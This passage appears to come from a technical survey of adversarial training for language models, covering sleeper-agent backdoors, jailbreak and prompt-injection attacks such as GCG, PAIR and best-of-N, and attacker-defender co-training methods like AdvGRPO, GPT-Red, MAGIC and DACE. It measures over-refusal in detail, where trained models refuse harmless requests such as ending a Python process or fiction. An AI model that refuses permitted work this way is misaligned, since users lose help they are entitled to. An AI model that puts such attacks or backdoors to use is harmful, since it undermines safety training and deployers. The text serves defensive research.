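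The search never used the real trigger, so the result does not show that adversarial training always hides backdoors. Min and colleagues' image experiments suggest that training on the real trigger can produce a lasting repair. The language models' backdoors were also planted deliberately, and faults that a model acquires naturally might respond differently.

Later work at Anthropic, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that a linear classifier reading the backdoored models' internal activations could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, without having seen examples of the trigger. The researchers cautioned that this might depend on how the backdoors had been planted. The classifier does not remove the backdoor, but a repair method could search the activations directly, without needing to guess the trigger's exact words.

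## Training language models against perturbed inputs and activations

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a reworded or extended prompt, known as a jailbreak, can often get an answer anyway. Adversarial training searches for jailbreaks and trains the model to refuse them too. It alternates between search and model updates, as it does for images, but searching over text takes far more computation, and errors and clean accuracy have to be defined differently.

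### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PGD can change a pixel by a small amount, such as 2/255, but it cannot change text in small steps because a token can only be swapped for a different one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. The best-known token search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), took 20 minutes to find one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences.

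The harm is also a whole answer, not a wrong label. Each training example therefore has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The defender minimises

ln p_θ(h | x) − ln p_θ(r | x)

on attacked versions of x, where p_θ(h | x) is the probability that the model writes h in reply to x. The "away" term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the "toward" term makes the refusal more likely. The attacker usually looks for the change to x that makes h most likely.

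Clean accuracy includes both ordinary capability and helpfulness on harmless requests. Researchers measure capability with tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Over-refusal reduces helpfulness, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes it as refusal that spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones. The paper notes that the usual tests for over-refusal consist of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The most common test, XSTest, has 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process.

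### Storing attacks between updates

*HarmBench* also introduced a training method, R2D2, that saves computation by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve them with five GCG steps against the current model.
2. Update the model with the toward term, a version of the away term and an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.
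3. Keep the improved prompts in the pool. After every 50 updates, reset a random fifth of it.

The idea comes from "free" training of image classifiers. Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight graphics processors. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the trained model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without adversarial training.

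### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Before any other computation, a model turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search there. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), ten signed gradient steps find a perturbation of limited length for each embedding in the prompt. With e for the prompt's embeddings and δ for the perturbation that makes h most likely, the update minimises the average of

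ln p_θ(h | e + δ) − ln p_θ(r | e + δ) − ln p_θ(u | b)

where b is a harmless prompt and u a good answer to it. One attack takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570. The whole training run takes 234,000, compared with 166 million for R2D2.

Robustness to embedding perturbations largely carried over to text attacks, even though a perturbed embedding seldom corresponds to any real token. On 40 test requests, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% for Mistral-7B and from 70% to 5% for the smaller Gemma-2B. PAIR's success rate against Mistral-7B fell only from 90% to 77.5%. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for this transfer based on simplified transformers, for which it derives a bound that improves as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

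Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the search further into the model, to the activations that one layer passes to the next. If f is the part of the model before the perturbation and g the part after it, the attacker looks for the δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) most likely to produce the harmful answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four layers at once, in addition to the embeddings. They expected this to work better because activations represent text more abstractly, so the search can trigger a failure without finding the words that would cause it. (They also used LAT to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, the problem that *Sleeper Agents* had raised.)

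On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% with refusal training alone and to 0.9% with LAT. LAT reduced MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. LAT took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took more than 6,000 times as much. Combining LAT with R2D2 made training unstable.

The inner search still takes the most computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. They run the search on a slimmed-down copy of the model and train only a tiny share of the parameters. This cuts computation by 29.6% but moderately reduces robustness, and they tested it only on text classifiers.

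### The cheap solution of refusing everything

A model that refuses every prompt does very well on the toward and away terms, but it is as useless as REGLO's network with a zeroed last layer. The utility term, −ln p_θ(u | b), penalises this behaviour because a model that refuses a harmless prompt b gives the good answer u a low probability.

The loss terms are hard to balance because the away term has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful answer from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the loss by another 6.9, even though the answer was already very unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests, so CAT almost ignores improvements beyond a cut-off. Their other method, CAPO, uses no harmless data. Let m be the increase in ln p(r) − ln p(h) compared with the original model. CAPO minimises (m − 1/(2β))²,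 so with β = 0.25 the target for m is 2. On the small model Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced PAIR's success rate from 40% to zero, and the model still answered 90% of 40 harmless requests. With CAT, PAIR's success rate stayed at 40% and the model answered 65% of the harmless requests.

A small example shows how a safety score can hide the damage. Suppose we test a model on 100 attacked harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, of which 20 are plain requests and 80 contain alarming words:

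| | Harmful prompts refused | Plain requests answered | Alarming but harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 75 of 80 |
| After training | 95 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Refusing everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |

Training raises the safety score from 60% to 95%, and a check on plain requests shows no problem. But the model now answers only 60 of the 100 harmless test prompts, down from 95. The total number of correct decisions is still 155 out of 200. Whether the new model is better depends on how common and how serious each kind of error is in use. If 1% of real requests were attacks and the rest resembled the harmless test prompts, training would add 99 unnecessary refusals for every harmful answer it prevented. Most real requests are plainer than those prompts, so the true ratio would be lower.

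Published evaluations have missed over-refusal in much the same way. One cause is a short or easy set of harmless prompts. In *MixAT* (2025), a Zephyr-7B model trained with CAT answered 97.5% of 40 harmless requests but only 50.8% of the XSTest prompts. The original model answered 98.8% of the latter. The Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which had answered almost everything in their own test, answered about a third fewer XSTest prompts than the original Llama-3 in three later evaluations. (The absolute scores differ a lot between these evaluations. They put the original model at 66%, 80% and 98%, so XSTest figures from different papers are not comparable.)

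Formatting can also hide refusals. A chat model normally receives each message inside a template that marks who is speaking, but evaluators usually run MMLU without it. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. It also answered only 42.5% of their 40 harmless requests, which were phrased as commands, like the harmful requests used in training. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely, so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing. The ARC science test cannot reveal refusals at all, because it only compares the probabilities of the answer options and the model never writes an answer.

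### Distributional Adversarial Training

Models trained with these methods can resist an elaborate GCG attack and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to the training prompts. The inner search finds the worst perturbation near each prompt, but a few hundred prompts cover few of the ways people can phrase a request.

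Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), adds a source of new prompts. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt, while a diffusion language model can also fill in a prompt that fits a given answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were about to train. They then perturbed the embeddings of these prompts as in CAT. DAT solves

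min_θ average of max_δ [ln p_θ(h | x + δ) − ln p_θ(r | x + δ)] + λ · average of KL(p_θ₀(b) ‖ p_θ(b))

where the first average is over harmful answers h and sampled prompts x. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts b close to those of the original model θ₀.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on 100 other harmful behaviours. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. MixAT applies embedding perturbations to reworded prompts, and the version shown also trains on GCG attacks.

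| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Sampled prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

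DAT needs sampled prompts to protect against Inpainting and embedding perturbations to protect against best-of-N, since neither works against both attacks. Its over-refusal is the same as CAT's, but on Qwen2.5-14B it answered fewer XSTest prompts (46.4% compared with 54.4%). On that model, DAT reduced the success rate of any attack to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT.

Increasing the number of sampled prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

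Nearly all of DAT's advantage over CAT is on Inpainting, an attack whose prompts come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training prompts. The two methods are about equally robust to the other attacks. The experiments therefore show that sampling covers prompts of this kind very well, but they are weaker evidence about other phrasings. Hu and colleagues prove that training on sampled prompts approximates training on all natural ones if the generator closely matches the real distribution of prompts, which is hard to check.

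Other recent methods also change which examples the model trains on. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2026) gives more weight to the attacked prompts with the highest loss. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that latent adversarial training (LAT) elicits too narrow a range of harmful behaviour during training, and reports that searching without fixed target answers improves robustness without causing excessive refusals.

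### Adversarial Self-Distillation

All of these methods train the model mainly to begin with a refusal. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski asked whether a model can also stop once it has started a harmful answer. A fixed refusal provides no training signal for this, because its text never includes the opening words of a compliant answer. The away term does cover those words, but it discourages only one particular continuation, and the model can continue harmfully in other words.

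Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) uses the model as its own teacher. Each round works as follows:

1. Attack the current model with five kinds of attack, about 228,000 attempts in all. Keep up to 16 successful prompts per behaviour and attack.
2. Let the model, called the student, answer an attacked prompt x̃, and select the answers that a judge model rates as harmful.
3. Show a frozen copy, the teacher, the original request x and the same partial answer. Record which tokens it would write next at each position.
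4. Update the student to match the teacher at every position. Do the same on harmless prompts, where both see the same text.

After each round, the student becomes the next teacher. For an answer y of R tokens, the loss on harmful requests is roughly

(1/R) Σₜ KL(p_θ(· | x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_θ₀(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Suppose the student is partway through a harmful answer and has a 90% probability of continuing it and a 10% probability of abandoning it. The teacher, which is given the plain request, would abandon the answer with probability 60%. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.55, and reducing it makes the student more likely to abandon the answer.

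Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that the student's and teacher's chances of eventually refusing differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the expected total divergence over the rest of the answer. If the choice above determined whether each model refused, K would be 0.55 and the bound 0.52, close to the actual difference of 0.5. The guarantee is useful only if the teacher itself eventually refuses, so for Llama-3 they told the teacher in an added instruction that the request is harmful. ASD averages the divergence instead of summing it and trains on only some answers, so a small training loss does not guarantee a small K.

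They tested ASD and earlier methods on the same 100 behaviours:

| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| ASD, 5 rounds | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| DAT, then 2 rounds of ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| LAT | 96% | 52.8% | 61.9% |
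| DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| ASD, 7 rounds | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

DAT does worse here than in its own paper, mainly because this version of PAIR is much stronger. ASD's lead is also largest on PAIR, which was used in ASD's training but not in DAT's. Since ASD was trained on almost the same kinds of attack as those in the test, its robustness to new kinds is unknown.

The alternation nearly eliminated successful attacks on the training behaviours. For Llama-3, the first search yielded 4,453 successful prompts and the eighth yielded one. On the test behaviours, however, the rate at which any attack succeeded fell to 8% after seven rounds, then rose to 14% after nine and 16% after ten. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report round seven because it had the lowest rate on this test, so the 8% probably slightly understates the model's vulnerability.

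### Recovering from a compliant opening

To test recovery directly, Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave each model the first few tokens of a compliant answer and let it continue. Without this opening, the DAT and ASD versions of Qwen almost always refused. When given eight tokens, the DAT version no longer refused directly, while the ASD version still refused in a substantial share of cases. The DAT version still seldom gave harmful help, and its text usually stopped or fell into a loop instead.

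The results on Llama-3 do not support the claim that ASD recovers better. After eight tokens, both models complied 9% of the time, and DAT explicitly refused more often than ASD (16% compared with 6%).

Clearer evidence suggests that DAT teaches Qwen one sentence instead of a general habit of refusing. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 replies to harmful requests, 99.7% of DAT's were identical, while nearly all of ASD's were different from one another. DAT made its own refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that", more likely and other refusals far less likely, whereas ASD made all of them slightly more likely.

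### What the harmless prompts contribute

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also removed the harmless prompts from training, in a one-round experiment on Llama-3. Without these prompts, the ASD-trained model had an attack success rate of 1%, but it refused all 250 XSTest prompts. When training included the harmless prompts, the model answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts, but attacks succeeded on 98% of behaviours. MMLU accuracy was 63.0% without the harmless prompts and 63.9% with them, so a capability test would barely have distinguished the model that refused every XSTest prompt from the one that answered most of them.

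Ordinary training on the teacher's refusals did almost as badly, even with harmless data. After three rounds, attacks succeeded on only 2% of behaviours, but the model answered just 3.6% of XSTest. The model trained with ASD answered 44.0% at a similar level of robustness, but its run also used a lower learning rate, and half of its harmless prompts were chosen because they resembled harmful ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore do not claim that the ASD loss itself is superior.

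The choice of harmless prompts may explain much of the difference between the two ASD models. Qwen's harmless training data contained only ordinary conversations, and its over-refusal was worse than DAT's. It refused 68% of harmless prompts that used a word with a second, violent meaning, up from 8% before training. Most of its 170 refusals were indirect and only one was flat, so a check for standard refusal phrases could have missed most of the problem. Some refusals contained the requested help. In one, Qwen called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so.

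Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Refuse without Refusal* that stock refusals in safety training data cause this sensitivity to alarming words. Models trained on explanations of why a request is harmful, without the refusal sentence, wrongly refused fewer requests and were about as safe. But stock refusals cannot be the only cause, because Qwen also became more sensitive to such words under ASD, which does not train on stock refusals.

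## Training an attacking and a defending language model together

The methods in the previous section mostly search for attacks with a fixed procedure, such as gradient steps on the embeddings. Attacker-defender co-training instead uses a second language model to search for attacks. This attacker learns from its successes and keeps its weights from one round to the next, so it adapts to the defender. But it can also fall behind the defender, or settle on a few strategies that leave most of the defender's weaknesses untested.

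### One round of training

A typical round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a harmful request and writes a prompt meant to make the defender fulfil it.
2. The defender sees only this prompt and answers it.
3. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning turns the scores into rewards and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

Most recent studies use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

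Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts for one request, and the four that succeed each get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

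The attacking and defending models need to be fairly well matched. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that the defender dominates if both start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. They train the attacker alone first, then alternate, freezing one model while the other is updated ten times. Other methods update both models after every round, or use a single model in both roles.

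### The rewards in AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel's group published its method, AdvGRPO, in June 2026. The judge, GPT-4.1, gives three main scores between 0 and 1:

- The attack score A measures how far the defender's answer fulfils the harmful request. The answer has to be on topic and either harmful or detailed.
- The prompt score P measures whether the attacker's prompt is coherent, keeps to the request and follows the assigned strategy.
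- The helpfulness score H measures whether the defender's answer to a harmless prompt is relevant and detailed.

The attacker's reward combines A and P. Attackers that reason before writing are also rewarded for focused reasoning. The defender's reward is 1 − A on harmful requests and H on harmless ones. Like the utility term in the previous section, H discourages the defender from refusing everything.

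This has to work before the defender starts refusing every prompt. If the defender flatly refused a harmless prompt in every attempt, all the attempts would score zero, and GRPO would have no better answer to reinforce. H stayed high throughout the AdvGRPO runs.

The method also normalises each score by its own standard deviation before adding the scores together, which gives them equal influence unless the researchers choose different weights. If A typically varied by 0.5 between attempts and P by only 0.05, A would have ten times as much influence in a plain sum.

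Bullwinkel and colleagues compared AdvGRPO with two earlier methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. Self-RedTeam uses one model in both roles, with directly opposed rewards. AdvGame, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), trains two separate models, each with its own reward. Paulus and colleagues argue that the game is not zero-sum because the two sides' aims differ but are not exactly opposite. For example, both sides fail if the attacker's prompt turns into nonsense and the defender replies with nonsense. Robey's group made a similar change for image classifiers by giving the attacker and defender different losses. AdvGame learns from pairs of better and worse outputs because Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable.

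All the defenders in the table started as the same Qwen2.5-7B model. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks found online. The first three columns of figures show how often attacks succeed, and the next two show how often the model answers harmless prompts.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | DAN | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest | MMLU |
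|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 73.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 71.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 73.3% |

AdvGame is much more robust on WildJailbreak and DAN, but the share of XSTest prompts it answers is 14 points lower than the original model's. AdvGRPO keeps nearly all of the original's helpfulness on XSTest, but more attacks succeed against it. Training against the larger attacker made the AdvGRPO defender more robust but lowered its helpfulness on WildJailbreak by seven points.

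In these runs, the rewards fluctuated as the models adapted to each other, then levelled off after around 500 steps. Switching between the models after every update instead of every ten barely changed the attack success rate on WildJailbreak (22.9% compared with 21.8%). The rate rose to 32.1% without the attacker's initial training, but the standard deviation over three runs was 17 points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

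### GPT-Red

The largest case is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it from GPT-5.5 with about as much computation as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. In an indirect injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. In a direct one, a user writes a message to try to override instructions that should take priority, such as the developer's.

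In each round, the attacker may change one piece of content that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender first, but only the final version counts, and the attacker gets no reward if it breaks the rules on what it may change. The defender then continues its task. Its reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the task, so it can't do well by abandoning the task whenever something looks suspicious. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

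Wallace and colleagues used smaller runs to study how the attacker and defender changed during training. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. The defender's robustness on separate tests rose fairly steadily, and it rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against attackers that did not learn.

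These dips could be part of a cycle like the one in the xy game, with the attacker rediscovering old strategies and forgetting newer ones. To check, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better, whichever defender they faced, so the attacker was making lasting progress.

With only one defender, however, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, which the reward encourages. Suppose strategy A succeeds 60% of the time and strategy B 50%. The attacker then gets the most reward by always using A, even though B may expose a different weakness. Now add a second defender, against which A succeeds 20% of the time and B 60%. Averaged over the two defenders, always using A succeeds 40% of the time, always using B 55%, and using the better strategy against each defender 60%.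 The attacker now gets more reward if it learns both strategies and tests which one works.

GPT-Red therefore trained against a range of models, up to and including GPT-5.5. In an early run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to individual defenders.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists the attacks

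OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. The main results depend heavily on who wrote the test attacks:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A hard class of direct injections | Resists 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) | An attacker trained to specialise in them |
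| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Resists from just over 50% to 89% | OpenAI's automated attackers |
| Held-out exercise on indirect injections | Under 4% of attacks succeed | GPT-Red |
| Indirect injections from a 2025 competition | Resists 100% | People |

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% covers several generations of models, so improvements other than training on these attacks may have contributed. The exercise with under 4% success used new scenarios, but the attacker was still GPT-Red. Low success there could mean that GPT-5.6 is robust in general, or only to the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. The competition provides independent evidence, but people wrote those attacks against earlier models, so it does not show how well they could do if they adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6.

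OpenAI updated its figures in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against the version called Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time against the three versions tested.

Wallace and colleagues say their evaluations also cover over-refusal, but they give no figures for it. The largest co-training run therefore provides no evidence on how much this kind of robustness reduces helpfulness.

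### More successful attacks with less variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of strategies. They tried two remedies that keep the model's word choice more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can word the same strategy in many ways, so random wording does not ensure varied strategies.

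*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this loss of attacker diversity in three runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. Each run had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, with no reward for variety.

To measure variety, an encoder turned each attack into a vector, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks written for the same harmful request. Diversity retention is this average divided by its value for the untrained attacker. In the first run, the distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143 by the last update, so about 64% of the original diversity remained. A separate set of attacks drawn at the end of each run gave these results:

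| Run | Diversity retained | First-attempt success, before and after | Rise in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4%, 85% | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0%, 58% | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0%, 77% | 1.8 points |

The success rates are against the original defender, so they show how much the attacker improved without mixing in changes to its opponent.

Diversity fell unevenly. In two runs it first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value. In the first run it was at 0.66 times its starting value after 16 updates, then 0.83 two updates later. Tava had decided in advance to count a run as less diverse only if it had clearly lost at least a quarter of its diversity while its attacks remained effective. No run met this test after four or eight rounds, but all three did after 12.

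The size of the diversity loss is less certain than the close agreement between the runs suggests. Tava ended training early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that diversity had dropped below the threshold. Stopping at that point may make the result look stronger than it is. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Comparing attacks of similar length gives a retention of 0.68 to 0.72.

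The experiment also had no run with a frozen defender, so it can't show whether co-training caused the loss. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers were even more likely to collapse onto a few strategies when the defender wasn't trained alongside them. The reward for success is therefore a more likely cause than the defender's adaptation.

### MAGIC and its equilibrium

A defender trained against a narrow attacker may resist that attacker but fail against others. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best answer to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker would never write.

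Let r(x, y) be the defender's reward for giving answer y to prompt x, where a negative reward means the answer is unsafe. Suppose every prompt has a safe answer, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least zero. Wen and colleagues prove that the defender then never gives an unsafe answer at equilibrium. If it sometimes did, it could raise its expected reward by giving the safe answer instead, so it would not be playing its best response.

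The proof is valid, but it assumes that the defender already responds optimally to every prompt and uses no property of the attacker. Training does not ensure optimal responses to every prompt, because the defender trains only on prompts that the attacker writes. In the guarantee, "safe" also means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate it by alternating GRPO updates between two separate models.

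On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 70.1% to 19.8%, and the share of XSTest prompts the model answered rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.5%. On the 14B model, attack success fell from 58.3% to 7.6%, but the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

Surprisingly, freezing the attacker made the 7B defender more robust on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time, but the defender answered only 81.2% of XSTest prompts. In this experiment, the learning attacker helped preserve helpfulness, whereas in OpenAI's experiment it also improved robustness.

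As training continued, progress became harder for MAGIC's attacker, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the game reached an equilibrium. But the game may have looked stable partly because the attacker had become worse at attacking. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) later tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. Its average success rate was 43.9% after 150 steps but 14.3% after 300, below the untrained attacker's 33.5%.

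### Attacker collapse and defender forgetting

Yu and colleagues define two ways in which co-training can fail. Both use a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, which gives 120 possible strategies. Let p be the share of attacks that use each strategy. The attacker has collapsed if

H(p) / ln 120 < τ

where H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ is the entropy and τ is a chosen threshold. The ratio is 1 if the attacker uses all 120 strategies equally often, 0.52 if it divides its attacks evenly among 12 of them, and 0 if it uses only one.

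The other failure is forgetting. Take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier time t₀, and replay them against the defender at a later time t. The defender has forgotten if the average of

success rate at t − success rate at t₀

is above a small tolerance. This definition misses an important case, however. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time when the attacker first finds it. The defender learns to resist it, and its success rate falls to 10%, but later it climbs back to 70%. The defender has lost most of what it learned, yet the formula gives −10 points, because it compares the final rate with the original 80%. Comparing it with the lowest rate reached since then would reveal the loss.

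Yu and colleagues' method, DACE, addresses each failure. To prevent collapse, it keeps an archive of successful attacks and gives the attacker a bonus for using strategies that are rare in it. The bonus is the increase in the archive's entropy from adding the new attack, divided by the largest increase any strategy could produce. If the entropy would fall, the bonus is zero. For example, if A and B were the only strategies and the archive held three A attacks and one B attack, another B attack would get the full bonus of 1 and another A attack would get nothing. Failed attacks get half the bonus.

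To prevent forgetting, the defender trains on a mixture of new and archived attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already used a replay method, with a single model as both attacker and defender. The method stores attacks that the model failed to resist and removes each one once the model answers it safely enough in a replay. An attack that still works half the time can therefore be removed after a single lucky refusal.

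DACE instead counts how often each attack has succeeded (s) and failed (f), and estimates its danger as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack has s = 1 and f = 0, so its estimate is 2/3. One refusal lowers this to about 1/2. DACE removes an attack only if its estimate is below 0.45 after more than two trials. Both counts shrink by 10% every round, so old results count for less as the defender changes. To choose attacks for replay, DACE draws a random value for each attack from the range that its counts make plausible, and takes the highest. This favours dangerous attacks but also retests some whose estimates are uncertain.

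After DACE training, WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC. The DACE-trained model answered 94.0% of XSTest prompts, the same as before training. Attackers from earlier rounds never succeeded against the defenders more than 1.88% of the time. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation remained a serious weakness, succeeding on 79.1% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% for the original model.

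DACE's attacker kept improving against unfamiliar models, reaching an average success rate of 67.7% after 300 steps. The evidence that it used a wider range of strategies is mixed. Late in training, it used 88% of the grid, compared with 46% for MAGIC's attacker. But their entropy ratios were 0.72 and 0.71, so the two attackers were almost equally varied by Yu and colleagues' definition of collapse. DACE's attacker evidently used many of the extra strategies rarely. After 300 steps, the two attackers therefore seem to have differed more in how well their attacks worked than in how evenly they used the grid.

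### Refusing harmless fiction

The kinds of prompts the attacker tends to write can also determine which harmless requests the defender refuses. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker no examples of jailbreaks, so it had to discover strategies through its reward, which is the product of two scores. The first is zero if the defender refuses and otherwise measures how specific and convincing the answer is. The second measures whether the answer still serves the original harmful request. An attack that obtains a detailed answer to the wrong question might score 0.9 and 0.1, giving a reward of 0.09, whereas averaging the scores would give 0.5.

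Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the defender, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. They first used reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone, after which the defender refused 48% of the training attacks that the original model had answered. They then trained it to imitate its best refusals, along with helpful answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

The average harm score against five attack methods not used in training fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. It fell by only 28.6% when the defender trained on attacks from PAIR instead, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. The reduction reached 76.0% by the third round of co-training, although each additional round helped less.

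The cost was large. On MT-Bench, the conversation test, the defender's score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. It refused none of 100 new Alpaca instructions but answered only 44.4% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts:

| Type of harmless prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
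| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

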